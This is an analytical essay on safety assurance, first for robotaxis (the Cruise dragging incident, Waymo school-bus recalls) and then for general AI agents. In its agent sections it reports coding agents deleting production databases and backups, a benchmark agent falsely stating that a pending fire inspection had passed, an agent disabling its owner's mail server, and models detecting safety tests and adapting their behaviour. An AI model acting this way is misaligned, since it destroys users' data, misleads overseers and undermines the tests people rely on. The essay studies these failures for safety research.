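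A limit on force might have worked better. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement strongly enough to activate traction control two seconds before the wheel-speed check triggered a stop. If the software had cut power at the first unexpected resistance after a collision, the dragging would probably have been shorter. But this rule could also strand a car on ice or against a kerb, and it would not detect a hazard that offers no resistance.

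The wheel-speed check that ended the dragging was meant to catch malfunctions in the car. It worked without a category for a trapped person because the woman's body changed how the wheels turned. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the taxi might have travelled up to 100 feet without the check.

### When the fallback is the hazard

When a driverless car cannot safely continue its trip, it falls back to a minimal-risk condition, usually a stop in its lane or at the roadside. Koopman calls the name misleading because the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it.

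Cruise's software chose between fallbacks after a collision in three steps:

1. It decided whether it had hit a vehicle or something smaller. It treated every unidentified object as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It located the impact at the front, rear, left or right.
3. It selected a response. A frontal impact with the pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop, but the side impact it registered led to a pull-over.

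The first step worked without the correct label, and Exponent concluded that the unstable classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to what the taxi did next. The second step went wrong because the software relied on a poor estimate of her position. An error in the map of the lane's edge made matters worse, as the taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it.

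"Front" was on the list and would have kept the taxi still, so the missing category does not by itself explain the choice of manoeuvre. The gap mattered once the taxi was moving, because without a representation of a person underneath, the software had nothing that could correct its first mistake.

Rueß and Burton's description of a safety proof shows why a gap like this is hard to find in advance. Let S be the set of known safe states, which they call the safety envelope. A manoeuvre M is safe if it always leads from one of these states to another:

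M(S) ⊆ S.

If the model has no variable for what is under the car, "stopped on a clear road" and "stopped on top of a person" are the same state in the model. Engineers could prove that pulling over is safe from that state, and the proof would be valid for the model even though pulling over with a person under the car is dangerous.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a defect that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and states that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. Koopman recommends more broadly that, after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone under the car, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five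 seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving by then.

Stopping to wait for help works only if the connection works and the stationary car is harmless. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that was attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network. Stopping to wait is also the wrong fallback when the car is on a railway crossing.

### The cost of false alarms

Stopping too readily can also put people at risk. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the figure at 74. Koopman and Widen say nobody has definitively linked any of these cases to an injury, but delays to a fire engine increase the risk to people who are nowhere near the car. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly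 after a crash.

Needless braking led to a separate recall. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions in which Cruise cars braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles and lists eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related. One cause it lists is a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said unexpected braking was much less frequent in its cars than among human drivers.

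Within about nine months, Cruise recalled its software both for moving when the car should have stayed still and for braking unnecessarily. Uber ATG had suppressed braking in Tempe because it feared unnecessary braking. Any safeguard that responds to anything unusual involves a trade-off between these two errors. Because anomaly detectors raise so many false alarms, a company has to measure both errors before it can say that such a safeguard makes the car safer.

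### Monitoring after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, ties this monitoring more closely to the safety case through safety performance indicators. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, by Koopman and Wagner, describes these indicators as measurements from operation that include early signs of trouble as well as actual losses.

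For example, a safety case might claim that the car stays behind a stopped school bus until the bus's red lights stop flashing. The indicator for this claim would be the share of encounters in which the car leaves early. If that share exceeds its limit, the claim is false and the company has to fix the car or revise the argument. An unnamed hazard has no claim, but it can show up in a broad indicator such as the rate of hard braking or of calls to remote staff.

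Tracking near misses can reveal a hazard sooner than tracking injuries alone. Suppose a hazard injures someone once every 100 million miles and causes 100 near misses for each injury. A fleet of cars that drives 4 million miles a week would record about four near misses a week but only one injury every 25 weeks, so the company would have time to act. This works only if the car detects the near miss, because a car that passes within inches of a child it never detected will log the trip as ordinary.

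### The positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner base their approach to release on this kind of feedback, to escape the approval trap that mileage testing creates. In their example, a company test-drives 10 million miles on public roads, collects 100 million miles of road data and simulates 10 billion miles. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the road data and a 90% chance of not appearing in the test drives. Test drives without a death would support an upper limit of about 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate in the RAND study.

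Under a positive trust balance, the company may release the car if its best estimate of the risk is acceptable, even though the upper limit is not. To do so, it must have tested as much as is practical, followed sound engineering practice, built a strong safety culture and committed to investigating every incident, including near misses. Koopman and Wagner rule out releasing a car that the company suspects is unacceptably dangerous and then waiting for fatal crashes to accumulate. They also reject the argument that standards at release can be low because updates will fix the bugs.

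The bargain assumes that the company will notice surprises, that the first one will be tolerable, that the fix will cover similar cases and that new surprises will become rarer. The recalls and investigations of the past three years give some reason to doubt each assumption.

### Whether anybody notices

Crashes are relatively easy to notice. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the regulator the same day, according to NHTSA (2026).

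Illegally passing a school bus usually leaves no damage. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations, and the district had counted 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026). Other hazards may go unrecorded, because few road users carry a camera pointed at the cars that pass them.

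A company can misclassify even a severe event. Cruise initially classed the San Francisco crash as a minor collision and raised it to the top level about two hours later. It was 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, before an engineer told colleagues that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA both omitted the dragging. Field feedback therefore depends on the organisation's categories as well as the car's.

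### Whether the first occurrence is tolerable

Waymo's recall filing over school buses lists no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. That was partly luck, since one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

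Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the crash, which Quinn Emanuel's report describes as their first pedestrian injury. That record did not indicate how severe the first injury would be.

The hazard may also recur before it is fixed, since every car in a fleet runs much the same software. Cruise took about three weeks to review its data and simulate similar cases. If a hazard arises once in 10 million miles and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, it will occur 1.2 more times on average during a three-week review unless the cars stop. Cruise, whose chief executive had called the crash an "extremely rare event", did not pause its whole driverless fleet until 26 October, 24 days after the crash and two days after California suspended its permit.

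### Whether the fix works for similar cases

School buses should be an easy test, because the hazard has a name and the law specifies how the car must respond. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on before it had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, and it filed the recall on 10 December. The NTSB, which puts the number of vehicles at 3,067, is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

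On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March, and stresses that a query is not a finding.

The total number of violations could have risen even if the update lowered the rate per encounter, because nearly a year of driving followed it, the fleet was growing, and the schools were watching closely. NHTSA has not published the number of encounters, which is needed to calculate that rate. But violations of a well-defined rule continued for months after the update, so a company needs strong evidence before it claims that a repair covers hazards it has not yet seen.

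Lessons also have to reach other situations and other companies. In 2024, Koopman and Widen listed robotaxis that had entered closed roads, including one that got stuck in wet concrete. Waymo issued its recall over construction zones two years later.

### Whether new surprises become rarer

A list of recalls cannot show how often new kinds of hazard appear, because it mixes new hazards with old ones and omits how far the cars drove between them. A company would have to count new kinds of hazard per mile. With a heavy tail of rare hazards, that rate can stay almost flat despite years of repairs.

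Growth makes the requirement stricter. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. If each car drives as much as before, the rate of new surprises per mile must fall by 80% to keep the weekly number constant. The company could expand in stages and tie each stage to the measured rate, rather than assume the rate will fall.

### Who bears the risk of the first occurrence

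The strongest moral objection to relying on field feedback is that the company decides how much uncertainty to accept, while strangers are exposed to the risk. The pedestrian in San Francisco had not ordered a taxi or agreed to take part in a test. Field feedback can protect people from a hazard only after someone else has encountered it.

Koopman and Wagner's main reason for releasing self-driving cars early is the harm that human drivers cause. Pedestrians do not consent to the risk from drunk drivers either, and people are also harmed when release is delayed. Waymo's published figures imply about 20 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per 100 million miles than human drivers would have had. On those figures, a new hazard that seriously injured one person before the company fixed it would cancel only a small part of the benefit.

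This argument is good for a fleet with such a record but much weaker for a company that does not yet have one. Cruise could not have justified its own risk in 2023 with Waymo's later results. The comparison also assumes that robotaxis replace human drivers. Koopman and Widen warn that they may attract passengers from public transport, which is far safer than either kind of car. The risk can also be spread unevenly. Of the fire department's 74 reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with an unusually high number of emergency calls.

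The harm that human drivers cause also does not excuse a company for leaving out a simple safeguard. Keeping a taxi still for a few seconds after it hits someone would barely have delayed the taxi's introduction, and could have prevented the pedestrian from being dragged.

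## Missing categories in general AI agents

A general AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out varied tasks. A coding agent, for example, can read files, run commands and change a company's servers. A general agent has no fixed set of labels like the four classes in the Tempe software, so it cannot lack a category in quite the same way.

### Four gaps

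Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up storage, and the agent deletes a database called "test-2". The payroll program was still reading from it, so nobody gets paid that month. Any of four gaps could explain the mistake.

| Gap | In the example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The agent's tools show the database's name and size, but not which programs use it | A tool that lists those programs |
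| Missing concept | The database is of a type invented after the model's training, in which other databases borrow data instead of copying it | Documentation of the new type |
| Unused concept | The tools show that payroll uses the database, and the model could explain the danger if asked, but the danger plays no part in its decision | A prompt or separate check that raises the question |
| Unlisted hazard | The developers' list of risks covers theft and sabotage, but not deleting data that another program needs | A longer list, or a safeguard that needs no list |

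An unlisted hazard is a gap in the developers' analysis, so it can occur together with any of the other three gaps, which are in the agent. A category can be missing in three places in a car, but only the hazard analysis applies directly to general AI agents.

When a concept is unused, the model can express the hazard but does not act on it, much as the Tempe software labeled objects "other" without treating them with caution.

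A hazard that developers failed to list may matter less for a language model than for a self-driving car. The Tempe software had no behaviour for anything its engineers had left out, but a language model may have learned about payroll databases from its training text even if its developers never considered them.

### Blind spots in simpler systems

Research on missing categories began with classifiers. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues looked for "unknown unknowns", the inputs that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. They grouped similar inputs and had a person check samples, concentrating on groups where errors had already turned up.

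Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. In their example, a driving simulator contains no ambulances. On a real road, the agent drives on when an ambulance approaches, because it cannot distinguish that scene from one without an ambulance. More practice in the simulator would not help. They define a simulator state s as a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like s:

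B(s) = 1 if A(r, π(s)) = 1 for some real situation r that looks like s.

Here π(s) is the action the agent has learned for s, and A is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 otherwise. One report of an unacceptable action proves that s is a blind spot, but no number of favourable reports proves that it isn't. If an ambulance is present in 1 of every 1,000 situations that look like s, 1,000 independent reports have a 37% chance of all being favourable.

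Ramakrishnan and colleagues used human feedback to train a model that predicts an agent's blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help when one is likely. In two simulated games, the model predicted blind spots better than simpler methods did. It relies on blind spots being correlated with something the agent can perceive, such as an ambulance's size or colour. It could have protected the payroll database if databases in use tend to be larger than abandoned ones, but not if the two look the same to the agent. A follow-up in 2019 addressed when people and agents should hand control to each other, since people have blind spots too.

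### Side effects of incomplete models

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews related research on harm that an agent does while carrying out its task. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through puddles and splash pedestrians. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor.

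A system can observe an effect without recognising that it is harmful. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches. Better sensors can help it detect the scratch, but they cannot supply that information.

The review covers several remedies:

- The agent pays a penalty for changing its surroundings, for instance by making earlier states unreachable. This discourages it from breaking a vase without anybody listing vases, but it can also penalise harmless changes.
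- The agent treats every feature it is unsure about as locked, and asks a person which ones it may change if it cannot finish the task otherwise.
- The agent learns from feedback which effects to avoid, and may sacrifice a limited amount of performance to avoid them. Because the task still comes first, this is unsuitable for safety-critical harm.
- A person rearranges the surroundings so that the agent does less damage.

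Most of these methods depend on the agent's description of the world. A penalty for change cannot count changes to things the agent does not represent, so it would not have protected the payroll program. Rearranging the surroundings avoids this limit but requires the person to foresee the damage.

### Ontological crisis

An agent's model of the world can also change while its goal stays the same. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent uses this model, its ontology, to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. Its goal is a utility function, U, which gives each state in the model a value. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, U may no longer apply.

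An agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc considers defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings instead, since these do not change with the model. But the readings are only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent might learn to manipulate them.

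De Blanc proposes a function φ that translates each state s of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. The agent values s at the average of U over the old states, weighted by φ(s). An algorithm chooses φ and a reverse translation so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other position got 0, as intuition suggests. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because both models contain a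 right-hand end.

Researchers now usually call this problem ontology identification. The Alignment Research Center discussed it in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it has learned in terms they understand. A language agent usually receives its goal in words, such as "protect the customers' data", and interprets them anew in each situation. This makes the goal less likely to become undefined, but the same words can come to refer to different things.

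### The argument from open vocabulary

Each of these older agents had a fixed set of features. A language model does not, which suggests an argument that it has no comparable blind spots:

1. People can describe any hazard that matters in words.
2. A language model can understand and produce almost any such description, even of something new, by combining familiar words.
3. An agent built on the model can act on whatever the model can describe.

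If all three premises are true, the agent has a category for every hazard. The second premise is largely right. Open-vocabulary object detectors need a person to name what to look for, but a language model can supply the names itself. It can also apply general knowledge to a case that nobody wrote a rule for.

Things that arose after an agent's training are often weak examples of missing categories. An agent that can read the manual for a new storage system can reason about the system, so the agent lacks a fact rather than a concept. A familiar word with a new meaning is more dangerous. If the new system uses "snapshot" for a view of live data, an agent may take it for an independent copy and delete the original. The agent has no obvious reason to open the manual, just as classifying a kangaroo as an "animal" did not indicate that it would jump.

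Some harms arise only from the combined actions of many agents. Suppose 10,000 office agents each book three refundable hotel rooms for a conference and cancel two on the last day. Each booking is within the rules, but together they leave 20,000 rooms empty. A language model can easily describe this hazard, but no single agent can see the total, and a larger vocabulary would not give it that information. Saisubramanian and colleagues list effects across several agents as an open problem, along with slow effects such as damage to people's health or cognitive abilities.

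Some tests now cover harm that builds up within a single task. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter that predicts risk, uses multi-step tasks in which risk accumulates before the agent violates a constraint, but someone still had to write down each constraint.

The third premise is the weakest, because describing a hazard when asked is different from noticing it unprompted.

### Describing a hazard and acting on it

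Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this difference. They ran agents in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates the responses of real tools. From 934 runs they selected 328 in which an agent had done something risky, and built three tests from each:

| Test | What the model receives | How it passes | Average pass rate |
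|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and the action | It says the action is risky | Above 98% |
| Identification | The full record of the run | It says the run is risky | 78.2% |
| Execution | The record up to the risky action, with the task to continue | Its next actions get the highest safety score | 13.3% |

The raw numbers exaggerate the gap. Every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests. The short descriptions also made some of the risks easier to notice. For example, the phrase "without verifying their importance" in a description of an agent deleting files already points out the mistake. The execution test used only situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, and counted anything below the top score as a failure.

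The remedies provide better evidence that models have concepts they fail to use. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test was 14%. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised it to 45%, and having the same model check each proposed action, with the help of an abstract description, raised it to 69%. Neither remedy retrained the model or gave it new facts about the situation, so in many cases the model must already have had the relevant concept. Some of the remaining failures could still be due to missing facts.

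Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its gap between identification and execution. But they tested models from 2023 to early 2025, and some newer models behave much more safely in similar tests.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and found that their priorities differed markedly between the two formats. Making an agent predict the consequences of its actions is also not enough to ensure safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on such predictions did not steadily improve safety.

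### Tests built from lists of risks

Developers usually test agents against a taxonomy, a structured list of ways they can go wrong. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used one with five dimensions and 16 subcategories. For each subcategory, experts wrote seven scenarios and a language model generated 100 more, of which 60 passed selection, for a total of 1,072 scenarios across all subcategories. In each scenario, a second language model pressured the agent for up to four turns, while simulated tools responded to the agent's actions.

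Across 12 agents, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but above 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. Among the subcategories, misleading context had the highest rate, at 77.9%. The rate for negative side effects was 61.9%.

One run is a clear example of an unused concept. An agent reviewing a building permit found, through its own tool call, that a fire-safety inspection was still pending. After two more messages urging it to keep things moving, the agent stated that all inspections had passed and closed the permit.

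The overall rate counts such runs together with those in which an agent lacked a fact, since the scenarios can hide some conditions from the agent. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario with two prompts, one expressing trust in the agent and the other warning it about safety. The warning made most models safer, which again suggests that they had the relevant concepts but were not using them. It helped less with misleading context and similar risks, where an agent may have lacked a fact or given in to pressure.

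The test provides little evidence about unlisted hazards. A run counts as unsafe only if the agent triggers the harmful behaviour defined for that scenario. An agent that handled the permit correctly but sent the applicant's home address to a contractor could pass. GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, applied the pressure and was the main judge, so a hazard it missed could be absent from all three stages. Other models' verdicts mostly matched its own, but those models used the same definitions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios cannot cover every failure.

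A direct test would leave one kind of risk out of an agent's safety training, then test the agent on it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to providing the materials for such a test in *SafeAgent*. They trained models on scenarios generated from ten kinds of harmful outcome, including privacy breaches and financial losses. The share of scenarios that Llama 3.1 8B handled safely rose from 12% to 62% on one test set and from 20% to 58% on another. But the first set came from the same ten outcomes, and the second drew on ToolEmu, which also covers privacy breaches and financial losses. The results therefore show that the training carried over to new scenarios, but not whether it would carry over to new kinds of harm. It would be more informative to train on nine outcomes and test on the tenth, repeating this for each outcome. Even this might be too easy, because people had already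 identified all ten.

*OSGuard* (2026) tests whether safety filters can classify the actions of computer-using agents as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. One filter had F1 scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.76 for the three labels (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). When the danger came from an extra safety constraint in the state of the task, no filter averaged more than 0.48. If the filters could not see the constraint, they may have lacked a fact. If they could see it, they may have failed to use a concept they had. The result is evidence about hazards missing from a filter's policy only if that policy left out the constraint.

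*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that renames a file and accidentally overwrites another with the same name. The command looks harmless, but the paper's safety filter can find the missing fact by using a tool to check whether the new name is taken. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the filter let through at most 5% of such environment-dependent harms and allowed about 96% of harmless actions. By default, it checks for risks to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information, which don't cover an office agent buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week.

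### Deleted data

The gaps can combine in accidents outside the laboratory. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, described one such accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, a coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Grigorev had put that website in the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude had advised against it.

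The accident happened in stages:

1. The state file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates.
2. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file.
4. The agent ran a Terraform command that destroys everything in the state file, on the grounds that this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. The file now listed the course platform, so the command deleted its database and the automatic backups.

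Amazon restored the database about 24 hours later, including 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

At the first stage, the agent lacked a fact. The last stage is harder to classify, because the agent had unpacked the file that listed the course platform. It may not have read the contents, and so lacked the fact, or it may have read them and made its decision without considering the danger. It probably didn't lack the concept, since Claude had recommended keeping the two projects apart. That advice also supports the open-vocabulary argument, because the agent recognised a risk in the shared setup without being asked.

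The accident resembles an ontological crisis in that the effect of the agent's command changed with the state file. Destroying everything in the file was a reasonable way to remove the duplicates before the change, but afterwards it meant destroying the course platform. Unlike in de Blanc's example, the old and new files described the same kinds of thing, so the agent could have found the problem by comparing them.

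Two months later, another agent did similar damage at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours.

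Cape Argus (2026) reports that when the company's founder asked for an explanation, the agent replied that deleting a database volume is "the most destructive, irreversible action". This reply makes it unlikely that the agent lacked the concept, but it does not show that the agent could have recognized the danger when it acted, because it wrote the reply after learning what had happened. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that the provider's system did not ask for confirmation. The agent may not have known where the backups were.

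A third case rests on weaker evidence, a Reddit post that its author later deleted. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a coding agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that 48,218 files were lost. Junctions are an old feature of Windows, so the model had probably encountered the concept in training. Its tools may have displayed them as plain folders, or it may have ignored the difference.

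In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, an agent disabled its own mail server to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had asked it to keep, which also cut off the owner's email. The study compares this mistake to the frame problem, the classic difficulty of specifying everything an action changes and leaves unchanged. A model that can explain what a mail server does probably has the concept needed to foresee this result, but the study does not establish whether the agent considered it.

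### Replaying a failure

Developers could often tell the gaps apart by restoring an agent to the moment before its mistake and running it many times with small changes. Tang and colleagues' execution test already restarts agents in this way. For PocketOS, developers could repeat the original situation in one set of runs. In another, they could add a general question, such as whether the action could destroy anything someone needs. In others, they could tell the agent that the backups were on the same volume, or explain how the provider's storage works.

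Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 20 of 50 unchanged runs, in 19 when it receives the general question, and in one when it learns where the backups are. A missing fact would best explain the deletions. If the general question alone reduced the deletions to one, it would be more likely that the agent had the relevant concept but had not used it, although developers would need to check that the question had not prompted the agent to look up the missing fact. Developers need to test both changes because a new fact can also draw the agent's attention to a danger it had overlooked.

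Investigators need a dated copy of the developers' hazard list to tell whether the hazard was on it before the accident, because replays cannot show this. They also have to avoid interpreting a broad entry such as "harmful action" to cover whatever happened.

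## Whether the automotive argument carries over to general AI agents

Replaying an accident can show which gap caused it, but a company that wants to release an agent needs a safety argument beforehand. For cars, ISO 21448 and mileage testing together supply such an argument, which rests on seven premises:

1. The system has a bounded function, and engineers can describe the domain in which it operates.
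2. People can recognise harm from its outcome, whatever the cause.
3. Engineers can search the space of triggering conditions and find most of those that matter.
4. The tests represent actual use.
5. The system stays the same after testing, and behaves in use as it did in the tests.
6. The system has a safe fallback.
7. The first failure of each new kind is small enough for people to learn from it.

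Cars don't fully satisfy these premises either. Waymo keeps changing its software, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian during its fallback manoeuvre. Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering assumes a human who can take over, predictable behaviour and a well-defined setting, and that autonomous AI systems undermine all three assumptions. Nolte and colleagues attribute more of the difficulty to the setting, because an open world causes much of it however engineers build the system. This suggests that a company can make an agent easier to assure by narrowing the range of situations it deals with.

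### An agent that pays invoices and sends email

Suppose a software vendor sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices and answers their emails. The vendor will accept at most one serious harm per million tasks, and counts any loss above $50,000 or any leak of confidential data as serious. By the same arithmetic as for event-free driving, the vendor needs about 3 million representative tasks without a serious harm to be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit.

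A single office that gives the agent 200 tasks a day would need 41 years to reach that number. A vendor whose customers give it 100,000 tasks a day would need 30 days, so volume is less of an obstacle than it is for cars. It is harder to make sure that the tasks are representative and that somebody notices every harm.

Even a clean test record supports only some claims about safety. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, describes a charity's agent that leaks no donor data in 10,000 tests. People might conclude that nobody saw a leak, that the agent passed the test suite, that it will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. If the tests are independent and representative, they support an upper limit of about one leak per 3,300 tasks, but no number of clean tests can show that a leak is impossible.

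Suppose the vendor then updates the model, and engineers see a one-in-20 chance that the new version has a flaw that causes a serious harm every 50,000 tasks. Even if the new version is otherwise harmless, the expected rate is one harm per million tasks, the most allowed. Another 150,000 clean tasks would cut the chance of that flaw to about 0.3%, so the vendor need not repeat all 3 million. But this shorter test would miss a flaw that causes two harms per million tasks 74% of the time. It is enough only if the vendor has good reason to think that any flaw in the update would cause harm far more often than the allowed rate.

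### Function and operating domain

An automated car only has to drive, and its operational design domain lists the roads and weather in which it may do so. A general agent does whatever the user asks, and a domain such as "office work" would exclude very little. An email that the agent reads may also contain new instructions.

A company can set a boundary through permissions, such as which accounts the agent can use and whom it can write to. Ordinary software can enforce this boundary exactly, whereas a car has to recognise that a road is closed. However, permissions don't control what the agent encounters, so an agent that can only answer suppliers may still receive a bomb threat or a supplier's bankruptcy notice.

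In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) deliberately study agents built for one task. They argue that a general-purpose agent is hard to secure because its wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

### Harm that people can recognise by its outcome

A crash leaves damage at a known place and time, but a wrong payment can go unnoticed until somebody checks the accounts, and a leaked customer list may surface months later or never. If the company notices only half of the serious harms, 3 million apparently clean tasks support an upper limit of two serious harms per million tasks instead of one. The company could measure its detection rate by planting harmless errors and counting how many its staff find, although staff may be worse at finding kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

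People also have to agree on what counts as harm. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. Without those definitions, a company has no acceptance criterion to test against.

### A searchable space of triggering conditions

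A car's list of hazards is short because a car can move in only a few ways. An agent with a command line has no comparable list, because the same delete command can remove a temporary file or the payroll records.

Doshi and colleagues stress that trouble often comes from combining tools that are safe individually. With three tools, the output of one can feed into another in six ways, and with 20 tools this rises to 380, not counting longer chains.

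Attackers make the search even harder. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, but a company cannot exclude them for an agent that reads strangers' email. A fraudster can keep revising a forged invoice until the agent pays it, whereas a mattress on the motorway does not change shape to fool the detector. The past rate of such failures is therefore a poor predictor of the future rate.

### Tests that represent use

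Roads change slowly, but people find new uses for an agent as soon as it becomes more capable. Its earlier test results can then become less representative of how it is used.

The vendor could have the agent process real invoices while a human clerk's decisions take effect. This would supply realistic inputs at little risk, but it would not show how suppliers react to the agent's emails, because they would be answering the clerk's. To observe those reactions, the vendor has to let the agent act, perhaps starting with a few customers and small sums.

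### The same system in tests and in use

Freezing the software version would satisfy only half of this premise, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute placed an agent in an isolated test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety* carries a December 2026 report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

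A test record could be much weaker evidence if the agent is more careful when it detects a test. If the payments agent detects 90% of its tests and is careful only in those, then 300,000 of the 3 million tasks are the only evidence about ordinary use. They support an upper limit of ten harms per million tasks. Evidence from real use avoids this problem, but it can be collected only once the agent is handling real money.

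Customers also need to know that they are using the version somebody tested. Audrey Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot currently confirm this for AI models. For some other software, they can compare a hash, a short code calculated from the program's contents.

### A safe fallback

Stopping is often safer for an agent than for a car. If an agent stops before paying an invoice, for example, the result is usually no worse than a late fee. But if it stops after sending the payment and before recording it, it may later pay again. Databases handle a similar problem with transactions, which either finish completely or leave everything unchanged, but a transaction can't undo an email that has already arrived.

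The agent also needs something to trigger the fallback. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reduces each situation to a set of yes-or-no facts and learns from past runs how one situation leads to another. It intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept about 80% of the original task completion. Stricter enforcement that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with prompting.

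Experts first have to define the unsafe states, such as a stove left unattended for more than ten minutes. The monitor can therefore predict a defined unsafe state even when it arises in an unexpected way, but it can't predict one the experts left out.

### First failures small enough to learn from

The positive trust balance depends on early failures being tolerable. A car crash usually injures a few people, whereas a flawed agent can make the same mistake for thousands of customers in an hour. Some of its mistakes, such as publishing confidential data, are irreversible.

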